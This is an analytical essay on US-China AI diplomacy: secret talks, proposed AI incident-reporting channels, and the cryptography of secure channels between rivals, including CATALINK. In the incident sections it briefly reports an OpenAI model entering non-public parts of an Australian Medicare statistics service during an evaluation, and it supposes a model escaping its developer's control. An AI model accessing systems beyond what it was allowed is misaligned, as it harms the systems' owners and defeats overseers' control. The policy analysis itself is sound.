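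Dmitriev called the transcript "Fake", but Ushakov did not question the recordings and the White House did not dispute them, according to PBS's *Steve Witkoff coached a Putin aide* (2025). A recording is much harder to deny than a rumour. One Republican congressman demanded that Trump dismiss Witkoff, but Trump called the conversation standard negotiating and sent Witkoff to see Putin again. The talks survived because Trump, the only person who could end Witkoff's mission, did not mind what Witkoff had said.

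Nobody has established who leaked the calls. UNN's *Leak of Witkoff's conversation with Ushakov* reports that a former intelligence official told The Guardian he was not surprised that a spy agency had the recording, but was very surprised that somebody had published it. Publication would probably make Ushakov change his telephones and habits, and the agency would lose a valuable source. Spies who overhear secret talks therefore usually keep quiet, and other governments may know about talks that negotiators have hidden from the public.

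### Would secrecy help governments limit AI?

The argument for secret talks on AI has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Leaders are willing to consider limits on AI that they cannot discuss in public.
2. They can make the necessary concessions in secret.
3. The few people in the room understand what they are limiting.
4. The companies, legislatures and allies who must later comply will accept the result.
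5. Secrecy would therefore help governments agree on limits.

Leaders may well be more flexible than they sound. Trump has said that he will leave the regulation of advanced AI as it is, so publicly offering Xi a limit on American developers would hurt him politically. In private, he could first find out what Xi would give in return. The two governments have announced a dialogue on AI, so he would only need to keep secret what they say there. He would also do better to send an envoy. The political scientist Eric Min argues that talks that begin at a higher level are less likely to stay private and lead to more posturing.

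Whether a leader can make a concession in secret depends on who has to carry it out. Kennedy could withdraw missiles because his own forces operated them. Xi and Trump could likewise restrict how their armed forces use AI, or quietly delay a new export rule. But if they agreed to stop companies from training models above a certain size, managers and engineers would have to know. Suppose that each person who knows a secret has a 2% chance of leaking it, independently of the others. The chance that nobody leaks is

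$$0.98^{6}\approx 89\%\ \text{with 6 people},\qquad 0.98^{60}\approx 30\%\ \text{with 60}.$$

A small group is also more likely to make technical mistakes. Two envoys might agree to limit "large training runs" without saying how to count several smaller runs whose results a company then combines. Their delegations could spend the next year arguing about it, as Smith's did over the order of the SALT agreements. Adding one or two government scientists to each side would reduce this danger at little risk to secrecy. An engineer from a leading company might know more, but would learn what the government was about to restrict before any competitor did.

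The weakest premise is that others will accept the result. Obama's partners were annoyed by the secret talks with Iran in Oman, but they accepted the outcome because they already wanted an agreement and had favoured allowing some enrichment before he did. American AI companies would learn that their government had agreed to give up some of their products without consulting them, and they could lobby Congress or go to court. Dutch and Japanese companies make much of the machinery for producing advanced chips, so a limit on computing power might also fail if their governments refused to help. The Program on Negotiation notes that critics may oppose an agreement more strongly when they think the process was unfair.

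Secrecy can also protect a government that obstructs talks. At an event reported by Tufts University, the scholar Mikhail Troitskiy warned that mediators in half-secret talks cannot say who is blocking progress and so take the blame themselves. If China or the United States refused every proposed limit on AI in a secret channel, companies and allies could not tell which government to press.

Pruitt thinks leaders can avoid flimsy agreements by taking enough time to build a broad coalition. For AI, leaders would use secret talks to find out whether a bargain is possible, then bring in companies, legislators and allies while the terms can still change. Some of them would leak details, and opponents would have more time to organise. But a limit that would collapse after a few months of public argument would probably not last for the years in which companies have to obey it.

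## Direct lines for reporting AI incidents

An incident channel carries only alerts, unlike secret talks, which are for bargaining. Ideally, an alert arrives before the other government has decided who is to blame.

An incident channel connects duty officers and technical specialists, who might report, for example, that a model has escaped its developer's control. It differs from a leaders' hotline, which presidents can use for anything, including threats.

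A government with a direct line to its rival can still choose not to report an incident unless it has a duty to do so. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, the Soviet government kept quiet until workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation. Later that year governments adopted a convention that obliges its members to report nuclear accidents whose effects could cross borders.

### Teleprinters, duty officers and empty rooms

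During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev had to rely on slow diplomatic channels. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) quotes Ambassador Dobrynin recalling how he handed urgent messages to a telegraph runner and prayed that the runner would not "stop to chat on the way with some girl".

The direct link between Washington and Moscow opened in August 1963. It used teleprinters, not the red telephone of popular imagination. Each government wrote in its own language and left the translation to the other. Officials preferred text because an interpreter can mishear speech and because writing gives a leader time to think. Operators tested the line every hour, often with passages of literature, so they would soon notice a fault such as the one in 1965, when a Finnish farmer ploughed through the cable. In 1971 the two governments also agreed to tell each other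 immediately about certain accidents with nuclear weapons.

The closest precedent for an AI incident channel is the pair of nuclear risk reduction centres that the United States and the Soviet Union opened in 1988. Their staff work around the clock and exchange standard notices about missile launches and other military activity. Most of the notices are routine, so sending one does not suggest a crisis. The exchange has proved fairly durable. Russia suspended the New START treaty and the notices it required in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, but said it would keep announcing missile launches under an older agreement.

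The lines between Washington and Beijing have a worse record. The two governments set up a leaders' hotline in 1998 and a defence line in 2008. According to Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Chinese leaders did not answer hotline calls after American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001. Washington called both events accidents, the kind of case an incident channel is for. China also left the defence line unused during Pelosi's visit to Taiwan and the balloon dispute. Even when both sides want to talk on that line, a call needs 48 hours' notice.

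Kurt Campbell, President Biden's coordinator for Asia policy, complained that earlier hotlines had "just rung, kind of endlessly in empty rooms". But the defence line appears to have worked at least once. Ruhl reports that General Mark Milley used it to reassure his Chinese counterpart during the war scare of 2020.

### Do hotlines work?

Founders Pledge, where Ruhl works, looked for evidence that hotlines help in a crisis and found very little. Governments keep most of the messages secret, and nobody can rerun a crisis without the hotline. Improving relations might also lead two countries to install a hotline and settle their disputes peacefully, even if the hotline itself did nothing.

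The best record of a direct line in use comes from the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, because all the messages Washington and Moscow exchanged over their hotline are now public. Founders Pledge classed about 86% of them as attempts to manage the crisis and about 5% as threats. The messages show how leaders used the hotline, but not whether it helped contain the war, which might not have spread anyway.

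In other emergencies, nobody seems to have used a hotline. There is no record of either superpower using theirs during NATO's Able Archer exercise in 1983, which some Soviet officials took for possible preparations to attack. India reportedly did not use its line to Pakistan in March 2022, after it accidentally fired a missile into Pakistani territory. But the Soviet Union is said to have used its link to Washington in December 1984 to explain that it had fired a stray missile by mistake, though few documents about the episode are available. The missile came down in Finland.

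Founders Pledge doubted that donors should pay for new hotlines, and thought it more urgent to learn why China does not answer the existing ones. Ruhl nonetheless argued in 2024 for an AI line, or at least an agreement to discuss AI on existing lines. He sees China's record as a reason to work harder to build a habit of crisis communication. That would help if Chinese officials stay silent because they lack practice or instructions, but it would help less if their leaders are using silence to show anger.

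### What Washington and Beijing agreed

*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that, before Xi's state visit in September 2026, American officials proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. The two governments then published a looser text, which provided for a channel for "SI incidents" in the American version and "AI incidents" in the Chinese one, and did not define an incident. SI stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's name for all AI. A Chinese duty officer who took the American term literally might think a fault in an ordinary model did not count.

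Bessent was more specific in his speech of 10 November. According to *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of the text the Treasury released, he expected a direct channel through which either country could promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models. China had not publicly adopted his threshold of seriousness, his call for prompt alerts or the implied rule about which country should warn the other.

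The hint could cause trouble. Ten days later, AsiaOne reported, Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. If each country is responsible for its own models, Beijing should report such attacks. But a Chinese developer that offers its model for free download cannot see what people do with it, and may learn of an attack after the victim. The channel would therefore need to carry questions from the victim's government as well as warnings from the developer's government.

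Shortly before the Shenzhen summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information about who would staff the channel, what would qualify for a report or what either government should do after receiving one. By early December, neither government had published these details or announced that the line was open.

The hosts may have been chosen because the dialogue began within the trade consultations under Bessent and He Lifeng. Finance officials would know whom to call if a model attacked a bank, but probably not if one helped somebody make a virus, and they wouldn't be the obvious people to explain a stray drone. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that during Xi's visit the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Reports of accidents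 with autonomous weapons might therefore go through the armed forces instead.

A binding duty to report looks unlikely. Stan quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, warning that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

### Competing designs

Elmgren and Koh work at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They published their provisional design after the Beijing summit of May 2026, when the two governments had agreed to a dialogue but not yet to a channel for reporting incidents. In their design, the State Department would be the American point of contact, with support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests new models by agreement with leading American developers. The Chinese foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI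 and assesses models before release. Each side would have both diplomats and people who understand the technology.

Another design, *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, specifies much more precisely when to report an incident. Ruhl's design is the broadest because he would include military systems and perhaps have each government announce large training runs in advance.

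| Question | Elmgren and Koh | *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System* | Ruhl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers? | Diplomats, with civilian AI specialists | Existing national contact points | A new line, or the existing leaders' and defence lines |
| What counts? | A sudden event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response | Death of or serious harm to more than one person, losses above $200,000, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure for over an hour | Accidents and unexpected behaviour by civilian or military AI |
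| What does a message contain? | Technical facts, without accusations or intelligence | A description of the model and the failure, its effects, whether it is contained, and next steps | Word of an accident, and perhaps notice of training runs and new military systems |
| How fast? | Faster than a diplomatic cable or the defence line | Within 48 hours | Within minutes in the worst cases |
| Is it voluntary? | Yes | Yes, and confidential | It could include duties, as the 1971 agreement did |
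| What happens in quiet times? | Regular exchanges that are not emergencies | A joint group of developers reviews reports | Both countries build a habit of using hotlines |

The thresholds would produce very different channels. A driverless taxi that seriously injured two passengers would qualify under the exact rules but not under Elmgren and Koh's. So would a fraud that cost one company $250,000, although banks routinely handle such losses. Officials who received hundreds of these reports might miss an important one. The exact rules also depend mostly on harm that has already happened. If thieves copied a dangerous model but had not yet used it, the rules would not require a warning, while Elmgren and Koh list theft by third parties among the risks their channel should cover.

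Some worrying events would probably fall below both thresholds. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of a statistics service belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, during an internal training and evaluation exercise. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia is an American ally, but if the service had belonged to a Chinese ministry, officials there might well have suspected espionage. A short explanation from Washington would then have been useful, even though nobody was hurt.

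The 48-hour reporting deadline is the weakest part of the design. Elmgren and Koh consider the defence line too slow for AI because arranging a call takes 48 hours, and a report that arrived at the deadline would be just as slow. It might be better to require a short first message within hours and the full description within two days.

Elmgren and Koh want civilian agencies to run the line because governments tend to cut military contacts first in a quarrel. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, would instead include both civilian and military specialists in a standing dialogue. The specialists would agree on definitions and procedures for alerts, exchange routine information and review incidents afterwards. Godek and Elmgren model the dialogue on the two countries' regular military talks on safety at sea. A review could be particularly useful after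 a near miss, because each side could explain what it had believed at the time and which message had changed its mind. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, also want the two governments to make a habit of talking before they need to.

### A stolen model

Suppose an American company discovers that somebody has copied the weights of its best model. Within hours, its engineers suspect that criminals are running the copy on rented servers in a third country and using it to break into Chinese banks. The attackers have got into four banks, and the number is doubling every 12 hours.

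The company may be the first to hold back, which would leave Washington with no warning to pass on. Its engineers think there is only a 40% chance that the attacking model is theirs, and want another day to compare its behaviour with the original's. Its lawyers worry about lawsuits and its sales staff about customers. The law may not require the company to report quickly. California's 2025 law on advanced models, for example, makes developers report stolen weights if the theft leads to death or injury, so a theft that had caused only financial losses might not qualify. Elmgren and Koh acknowledge that both countries' domestic reporting systems are underdeveloped.

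Suppose the company tells CAISI that afternoon. Diplomats want to alert Beijing, but the FBI would rather watch the servers for a few days and catch the thieves. Intelligence officers don't want to reveal that they can also see those servers. Others fear that a warning would show China how capable the model is, or suspect that Chinese spies stole it.

A warning could help the banks even if it might be wrong. Say that it would save them $500 million if the stolen model is responsible, and cost them $20 million in needless shutdowns if it is not. If *p* is the probability that the model is responsible, a warning does more good than harm when

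$$500p>20(1-p),\qquad p>0.04.$$

American officials will mostly count the effects on their own country. If a correct warning spares Washington suspicion that it would pay $40 million to avoid, but a false one causes embarrassment that it would pay $60 million to avoid, they will send it only when

$$40p>60(1-p),\qquad p>0.6.$$

At 40%, Washington will wait, although the two countries together would gain from a warning. An understanding that neither government will punish or mock an honest mistake might lower the cost of embarrassment to $20 million. Washington would then warn Beijing at anything above 33%, including the 40% case. The amounts are invented, but they illustrate why the design calls for confidential, non-punitive reporting.

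If the warning arrives six hours after the company first suspected its model, the attackers will have got into fewer than six banks. If it arrives after 48 hours, they will have got into 64:

$$4\times2^{48/12}=64.$$

A good first message would name the model, say how confident the engineers are and list the network addresses of the suspected servers. It would also deny that any American agency was directing the attack and promise an update in four hours. It could leave out how the thieves got in and how the company trained the model. Chinese banks could block the addresses even if they didn't believe the denial.

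The Cyberspace Administration could pass on the addresses within minutes but hesitate to reply. Confirming the break-ins might start a run on the banks, and naming the victims would show American intelligence where China's defences were weak. Chinese officials may also wonder whether Washington sent the alert to disguise an attack of its own. And if their investigators get hold of one of the servers, they will have the weights of a leading American model and might delay telling Washington.

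Beijing could send a short but useful reply by acknowledging the message, saying whether attacks had come from the listed addresses and naming an engineer for CAISI to contact. If the addresses matched, the company would be more confident that it had found the right servers, and Washington could press the third country to shut them down.

### Why the line might fail

Repeated false alarms would lead both governments to ignore the channel. A very high threshold for sending alerts would reduce false alarms, but it would also delay warnings until the facts were clear, leaving the receiver less time to act. Senders would do better to state how sure they are and promptly withdraw mistaken alerts. Officials could save minor incidents for a regular summary.

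Even a correct alert may be misunderstood. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries share no criteria for when to give notice and no understanding of how to respond. One government might then mistake a technical failure for an attack. Joint exercises, like those Xiao Qian has proposed, would let officials make such mistakes in a drill rather than in a real incident.

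A government could also use the line to lie. It might attack a rival's banks and blame a rogue model, or invent an emergency to see which systems the rival shuts down. No message format can prevent this, and a sincere denial looks much like a false one. But the receiver can check any network addresses, samples of malicious code and attack times in the report against its own records. A government could also blame a rogue model without the line, in a press statement. The line would be most dangerous if it persuaded the receiving government to stop investigating.

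Americans may worry about what honest reports give away. An alert about a stolen model reveals a security failure and perhaps a new ability, and a year of alerts could show which companies are careless. EconoTimes reports that Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests cooperation might begin with technical information that does not reveal sensitive details. That is easier for a cyberattack, where sharing internet addresses may be enough. If a model helps with biological weapons, even describing the failure could teach a rival something. Keeping quiet is safest for a government when nobody else can detect the incident. The Soviet Union could not hide Chernobyl for long, and banks would notice an attack even if Washington did not report it.

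American officials may also fear that China will demand concessions for taking part. Elmgren and Koh think the best protection is for both governments to want the channel about equally, and they see some signs that both do. Claude Mythos worried Chinese experts as well as the Trump administration, and China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. But a government that fears AI accidents could still demand concessions if it thinks its rival fears them more.

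China's habit of not answering remains the most serious objection to a direct line. During a public quarrel, a leader who takes a call undermines the message that she is too angry to talk. A written alert reduces this problem because an official can read it and block the addresses without replying. The unanswered calls of 1999 and 2001 are therefore weaker evidence against a text line than against another telephone line. The sender would still not know whether anyone had acted on the warning, so the two governments could agree to have the duty officer's system confirm receipt automatically. If they also exchanged a routine message every week, Washington would notice within days that Beijing had stopped reading, and could find another way to reach it before an emergency.

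## What a secure channel between rivals must provide

An incident line and a channel for secret negotiation carry different messages but need much the same protection. Allies who share a channel mainly want to keep outsiders out of it, but rivals also have to worry about each other, their own colleagues and whoever made the equipment.

Outsiders, such as a third country's spies, may try to read messages, block them or forge one that starts a quarrel. Each side's own agencies may listen in, which matters to envoys who are hiding talks from their colleagues, as Kissinger did. The other party may leak a real message or invent one, and encryption can't prevent either. A manufacturer can do the most damage, because it can weaken every device it sells. In 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and rigged many of the machines it sold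 to foreign governments. The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed the full story in 2020.

| Requirement | Exact meaning | Main threat |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy of content | Only the sender and the chosen recipients can learn anything about a message except its length | Outsiders and each side's own agencies |
| Integrity | The recipient can detect any change, including a message that somebody has deleted, repeated or moved | Outsiders |
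| Authentication | The recipient can tell who sent a message | Outsiders posing as one of the parties |
| Availability | Messages arrive within an agreed time even if somebody tries to block them | Outsiders, accidents and war |
| Forward secrecy | A thief who steals today's keys cannot read messages that she recorded earlier | Anyone who seizes a device |
| Protection of metadata | An observer cannot learn who wrote to whom, when or how much | Outsiders and each side's own agencies |
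| Provable authorship | The recipient can prove to others who wrote a message | A sender who breaks her word |
| Cryptographic deniability | The recipient knows who wrote a message but cannot prove it to others | A recipient who wants to expose the sender |

### Agreeing on a key while others listen

To encrypt messages, two governments need a shared secret key. In 1976 the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way to agree on one over a line that others can hear. Their method uses remainders, and "mod 23" means the remainder after dividing by 23.

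1. Washington and Beijing openly agree to use the numbers 23 and 5.
2. Washington picks a secret number, 6, and sends the remainder of 5⁶, which is 8.
3. Beijing picks a secret number, 15, and sends the remainder of 5¹⁵, which is 19.
4. Each raises the number it received to the power of its own secret.

$$19^{6}\bmod 23=2,\qquad 8^{15}\bmod 23=2$$

Both arrive at 2 as their key, because both have in effect calculated 5 to the power of 6 × 15. An eavesdropper has heard 23, 5, 8 and 19. To find the key, she must work out which power of 5 leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 23. With such small numbers, she could try all 22 possibilities by hand. Real systems use primes of more than 600 digits, and no published method could find the power in a useful time on an ordinary computer.

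An attacker who can change messages can break the channel more easily. She picks her own secret, 3, calculates the remainder of 5³, which is 10, and sends it to both capitals in place of the numbers they sent each other. Washington then calculates a key of 6 and Beijing a key of 5. The attacker can calculate both keys, so she can decrypt each message, change it and encrypt it again for the other capital.

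To stop an interceptor, each government must check that the number it received came from the other. Two officials can do this in person by comparing a short code that their devices calculate from the exchange. A phone call used to be a fair substitute, but software can now imitate a familiar voice. Members of an unofficial dialogue already meet in person, so they could compare codes at one session and write to each other securely until the next.

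If both governments delete 6, 15 and 2 after a conversation, nobody who later steals their devices can recalculate the key. The messaging app Signal goes further by changing its keys throughout a conversation. *A bit more on Twitter/X's new encrypted messaging*, by the cryptographer Matthew Green, explains that when he examined XChat, the social network X's messaging service, it encrypted each message to the recipient's one long-term key. A spy who had recorded a year of someone's incoming messages could read them all after stealing that key. Forward secrecy is little use, though, if the messages are still on the stolen phone.

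### Proof or deniability

A recipient can detect a forged or altered message by checking its tag, a number that the sender calculates from the message and a shared secret. Suppose Washington wants to suggest 10 inspections a year, and the two governments share the secret numbers 7 and 5. Washington multiplies the message by 7, adds 5 and takes the remainder:

$$(7\times 10+5)\bmod 23=6$$

One government sends the message 10 with the tag 6. An attacker who wants to change 10 to 11 needs the tag 13, and without the secret numbers she has a 1 in 23 chance of guessing it. Real tags are much longer, and in this scheme the two governments would use new secret numbers for every message.

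Beijing can be sure that Washington wrote the message, because only the two of them have the secret numbers and Beijing did not write it. But Beijing cannot prove this to anyone else, because it could have calculated the right tag itself, for 11 inspections or for 100. A newspaper that saw the message and the tag would have only Beijing's word that they came from Washington.

A digital signature gives the recipient proof of who sent a message. The sender signs with a private key that nobody else has, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If Washington signed its offer of 10 inspections, Beijing could show the offer to an ally or a newspaper, and either could confirm that it came from Washington.

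No message can let its sender deny writing it and also let its recipient prove who wrote it. To prove that Washington wrote a message, Beijing needs something that only Washington could have made. Washington then can't credibly deny the message, because deniability requires that Beijing could have forged everything it might show a newspaper.

Governments should sign a treaty text, because each will want to hold the other to its exact words. A tag is better for a tentative proposal, which a government may need to disown. One channel can offer both and let the sender choose for each message. The tag should be the default, because a government cannot take back a signature but can add one later.

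Automatic signatures can help prove that a leaked message is real, even if its sender never chose to sign it. In 2016 WikiLeaks published emails stolen from John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. Mail servers had signed many of them as a routine measure against spam, so outsiders could confirm that nobody had altered those emails. But people may believe a leak even without a signature. Most people believed the recordings of Witkoff talking to Ushakov, although nobody had cryptographic proof of what he said. Cryptographic deniability removes only one kind of evidence, so a government that wants political deniability has to worry about the other kinds too.

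### Revealing red lines at the same moment

Sometimes neither party wants to speak first. Suppose an American and a Chinese AI company want to compare how much of their research they would let AI do unsupervised before they paused. If the American company says 40% first, the Chinese company might answer 45% to keep its freedom, even though it had 30% in mind.

The companies can avoid this with a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint. In practice, nobody can find two different texts with the same fingerprint, or recover an unpredictable text from its fingerprint alone.

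1. Each company writes down its red line and adds a long random number.
2. Each calculates the fingerprint of the whole text and sends only that.
3. Once both fingerprints have arrived, the companies send the texts.
4. Each calculates the fingerprint of the text it received and checks that it matches.

The Chinese company can no longer move from 30% to 45%, because the new text would not match the fingerprint it sent. Without the random number, either company could calculate the fingerprints of all 101 whole percentages from 0 to 100 and see which one the other had sent.

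A company could still read the other's red line and then refuse to send its own, though everyone would know it had cheated. The companies could limit the damage by starting with a minor question, or by leaving sealed copies with a lawyer they both trust. The fingerprint also doesn't show that a company intends to respect the red line it wrote down.

### Hiding who is writing to whom

Encryption hides what a Chinese engineer writes to an American one, but anyone watching her connection can still see that she contacted a server abroad, and when. That alone could get some participants into trouble.

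She can send her message through relays, an idea that the cryptographer David Chaum published in 1981. Her device wraps the message in three layers of encryption. The first relay removes the outer layer, which reveals only the address of the second. The second removes another layer, which reveals the address of the third. The third removes the last layer and delivers the message, still encrypted for the American to read. The first relay's operator can see who sent the message and the third's can see where it is going, but neither can see both. If the relays are in countries that distrust each other, their governments are unlikely to pool what they know.

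A spy who can watch both ends of the channel can link sender to recipient without the relays' help. If a message of 2,000 characters goes in at 23:02:05 and another of the same length comes out three seconds later, they are probably the same message. A relay can make this harder by collecting 50 messages, padding them to equal length and sending them on in random order. The resulting delay hardly matters for a proposal but could be serious for a warning.

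A standing line between two governments needs to hide when they are talking, even though everyone already knows who is on it, because a sudden burst of messages would let a spy know that something had gone wrong. *Last Chance* (2020), a nuclear hotline design from the Nautilus Institute, the Stanley Center for Peace and Security, and Technology for Global Security, proposes sending encrypted data all the time so that real messages don't stand out. At 1,000 bytes a second, this would come to about 86 megabytes a day, roughly as much as a few minutes of video.

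### Equipment that both sides can trust

None of these methods helps if a device secretly copies each message before encrypting it. Neither Beijing nor Washington would trust the other's device with its warnings.

The Washington-Moscow link of 1963 avoided this problem because neither government had to show the other any of its secret ciphers. The link used commercial Norwegian cipher machines that combined each message with random characters from a paper tape, and the operators used each stretch of tape only once. Each government made the tapes for its own messages and delivered copies to the other's capital.

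*Last Chance* describes a modern version called CATALINK, from "cataclysm" and "link". It grew out of workshops at Stanford in 2019, where Eric Grosse, a former head of security engineering at Google, suggested a new kind of hotline for the leaders of nuclear-armed states. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, now runs the project. CATALINK would have three parts:

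- The Puck is a small computer for writing, encrypting and reading short texts. It would do almost nothing else, so experts could check all of its code.
- The Broker chooses a route for each message, for example by satellite, fibre-optic cable or radio.
- ROCCS is a network of relays that would keep running if the others failed, perhaps on ships or balloons. Its designers want it to work even during a nuclear war.

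To address the problem of trust, the designers would publish everything and leave manufacturing to others. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that each country would build its own Pucks with parts from its own suppliers. It could base the processor on RISC-V, an open standard that anyone may use, and have a factory it trusts make the chips. The core of the operating system would be seL4, a small program with a mathematical proof that its code does what its specification requires. Each sender would choose its own cipher, so China would not have to rely on an American standard.

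Governments would exchange cryptographic keys in person before any crisis. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, so 36 pairs would each need their own exchange. IST counts only eight existing hotlines between pairs of nuclear-armed states. Leaders would also need a password and a physical security key to use their devices, because a key exchange identifies the device but not the person using it.

One weakness of the Puck is its speed. *Last Chance* estimates that starting it and then writing, sending and reading a message would take about ten minutes at best. Governments could save time by agreeing on a set of messages and translating them in advance. The sender would get a receipt once the recipient's Puck had decrypted the message, which would partly address the worry that nobody in Beijing is reading.

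IST argues that nuclear rivals may not fully trust Signal or WhatsApp because they cannot inspect them. Signal does publish its code, but a Chinese official still could not check what was running on its American servers or what her phone's maker had put into the phone.

Building its own device protects a government from the other side's factories, but only at one end of the line. Every message also appears in readable form on the recipient's device. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a third country's spies have got into any one device, independently of the others. The chance that they can read a message is then

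$$1-0.95^2\approx 10\%\ \text{with 2 countries},\qquad 1-0.95^9\approx 37\%\ \text{with all 9}.$$

CATALINK's supporters count it as one of the system's advantages that a leader could write to eight others at once, but this feature would also make a hotline much easier to spy on. That risk may be acceptable when a leader is warning that a launch was accidental, but not when making an offer.

CATALINK is far from ready for use, though governments could evaluate its design now. Grosse published its experimental code on GitHub under the name n2vi, in *hotline*, and noted that it had exchanged a few messages but was "still a long way from a product". The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) still called CATALINK a blueprint in *New Video Narrated by Rose Gottemoeller Spotlights “CATALINK”* (2025). IST's *The CATALINK Brief* (May 2026) appeals for more state supporters and names no country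 that has adopted the system. An article that the European Leadership Network wrote with IST is more optimistic, describing the project as "beyond the conceptual stage" and ready for nuclear-armed states to evaluate.

The Swiss and German foreign ministries have promised support through 2027, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *CATALINK*. The better reason to trust the system is that no country would have to buy its Puck device from anyone else. Swiss neutrality is not enough by itself, because Crypto AG, the encryption company secretly owned by the CIA and West German intelligence, was also Swiss.

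Grosse wants only national leaders to use CATALINK, since uncertainty about who speaks for a country would defeat its purpose. But his licence lets anyone reuse the design, so the American and Chinese agencies that handle AI incidents could each build a simple text device from it and exchange their own keys. They would not need a network that survives nuclear war, so they could leave out ROCCS, the most ambitious part, and rely on the internet with a satellite link as backup.

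### A journalist in the chat

In March 2025 Mike Waltz, President Trump's national security adviser, set up a Signal group in which senior officials discussed air strikes on the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. Waltz mistakenly included Jeffrey Goldberg, the editor of The Atlantic. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth posted the planned times of the attacks before they began, and Goldberg read them.

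Signal's encryption worked, and the app delivered each message securely to everyone in the group, including Goldberg. The Guardian later reported that Waltz's phone had stored Goldberg's number under the name of a government spokesman. The officials had no routine for checking each group member's identity.

CATALINK's rules require users to exchange keys in person, so nobody could have added Goldberg with a tap. The organisers of an unofficial dialogue could do something similar with little effort, for example by having two organisers approve each new member, who would then compare codes with somebody already in the group.

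A few weeks later, a Reuters photograph showed Waltz using a modified version of Signal at a cabinet meeting. It came from TeleMessage, a company that archives its customers' messages. In May, 404 Media, a technology news site, reported that a hacker had broken into a TeleMessage server in about 20 minutes and taken the contents of some customers' messages. The hacker did not get messages from Waltz or other cabinet members. TeleMessage had advertised encryption from the phone to the customer's archive, but its server handled messages in readable form. The company suspended the service.

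### Keeping records of messages that disappear

TeleMessage's customers had a legitimate reason to want copies. US law requires federal officials to preserve records of their work, and those who do government business on a private account must copy the messages to an official account within 20 days. Waltz had set some messages in the Yemen group to delete themselves after one week and others after four. A watchdog group sued, and a federal judge ordered the officials to keep the messages they still had.

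Officials can keep a negotiation secret without destroying its records, which the law requires them to preserve and not to publish. Governments can keep diplomatic records classified for decades. They also need the records themselves, because without them a new president's advisers would have to ask Beijing what their predecessors had promised. Historians know how Kissinger's secret channel confused Gerard Smith because Kissinger kept transcripts of his calls and Smith kept notes.

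But a central archive undoes the protection gained by deleting old messages and keys from phones, because a thief can steal the archived copies instead. It also weakens deniability. Beijing may be unable to prove that Washington suggested 10 inspections, but a copy from Washington's own archive would prove it if it leaked.

A better archive would never receive readable messages. Each official's phone could encrypt a copy of each message with the public key of a records office, which would keep the matching private key offline and divide it between two people. Neither the archiving company nor a hacker who broke into its server could then read the files, provided the encryption remained unbroken for as long as the records had to be kept.

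American records law applies to officials, so a scholar in an unofficial dialogue may generally delete her own records of it. But if she briefs the State Department, the official's notes of that briefing become a government record. Organisers should tell participants this beforehand, since a Chinese delegate may have agreed to speak only because she believed nobody was keeping a record.

### Secrets that must last for decades

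A spy can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them later if a way to do so is found. *NSA Urges Immediate Move to Post-Quantum Encryption After AI Cryptography Warnings* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) has warned that adversaries are already doing this. Forward secrecy would not help, because the spy would break the mathematics behind the encryption rather than steal a key. The name of a Chinese scientist who spoke too freely may need protection for the rest of her life, much longer than a ceasefire plan, which may need it for a month.

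RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on the difficulty of finding the two primes whose product is a given large number. In 2020 researchers factored an 829-bit RSA number, a record at the time, and experts regard 1,024-bit keys as too short to be safe.

Most systems that still use RSA have keys of at least 2,048 bits. For the best published method, the work needed to factor a number *n* grows roughly in line with

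$$e^{\,1.923\,(\ln n)^{1/3}(\ln\ln n)^{2/3}}.$$

By this rough formula, a 1,024-bit number takes about 200 times as much work to factor as an 829-bit one, and a 2,048-bit number about 230 billion times as much. Better programming and more chips will not close that gap soon, but a better method might.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers, working separately with unreleased models, had found new mathematical weaknesses in other encryption that helps protect the internet. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public, but they are moving their own systems to post-quantum encryption (meant to withstand future quantum computers) in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

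The two companies did not name the methods concerned. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) criticised the US government for also keeping them secret. According to *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026), the New York Times reported on 7 December that the weakness was in elliptic-curve cryptography. Elliptic curves allow a more compact version of the Diffie-Hellman exchange, and Signal relied on them alone until it added a post-quantum method in 2023. By then, some American and Chinese experts had been meeting about AI for five years. If they arranged their meetings on Signal and a spy agency recorded the traffic, those early messages may be the first it can read.

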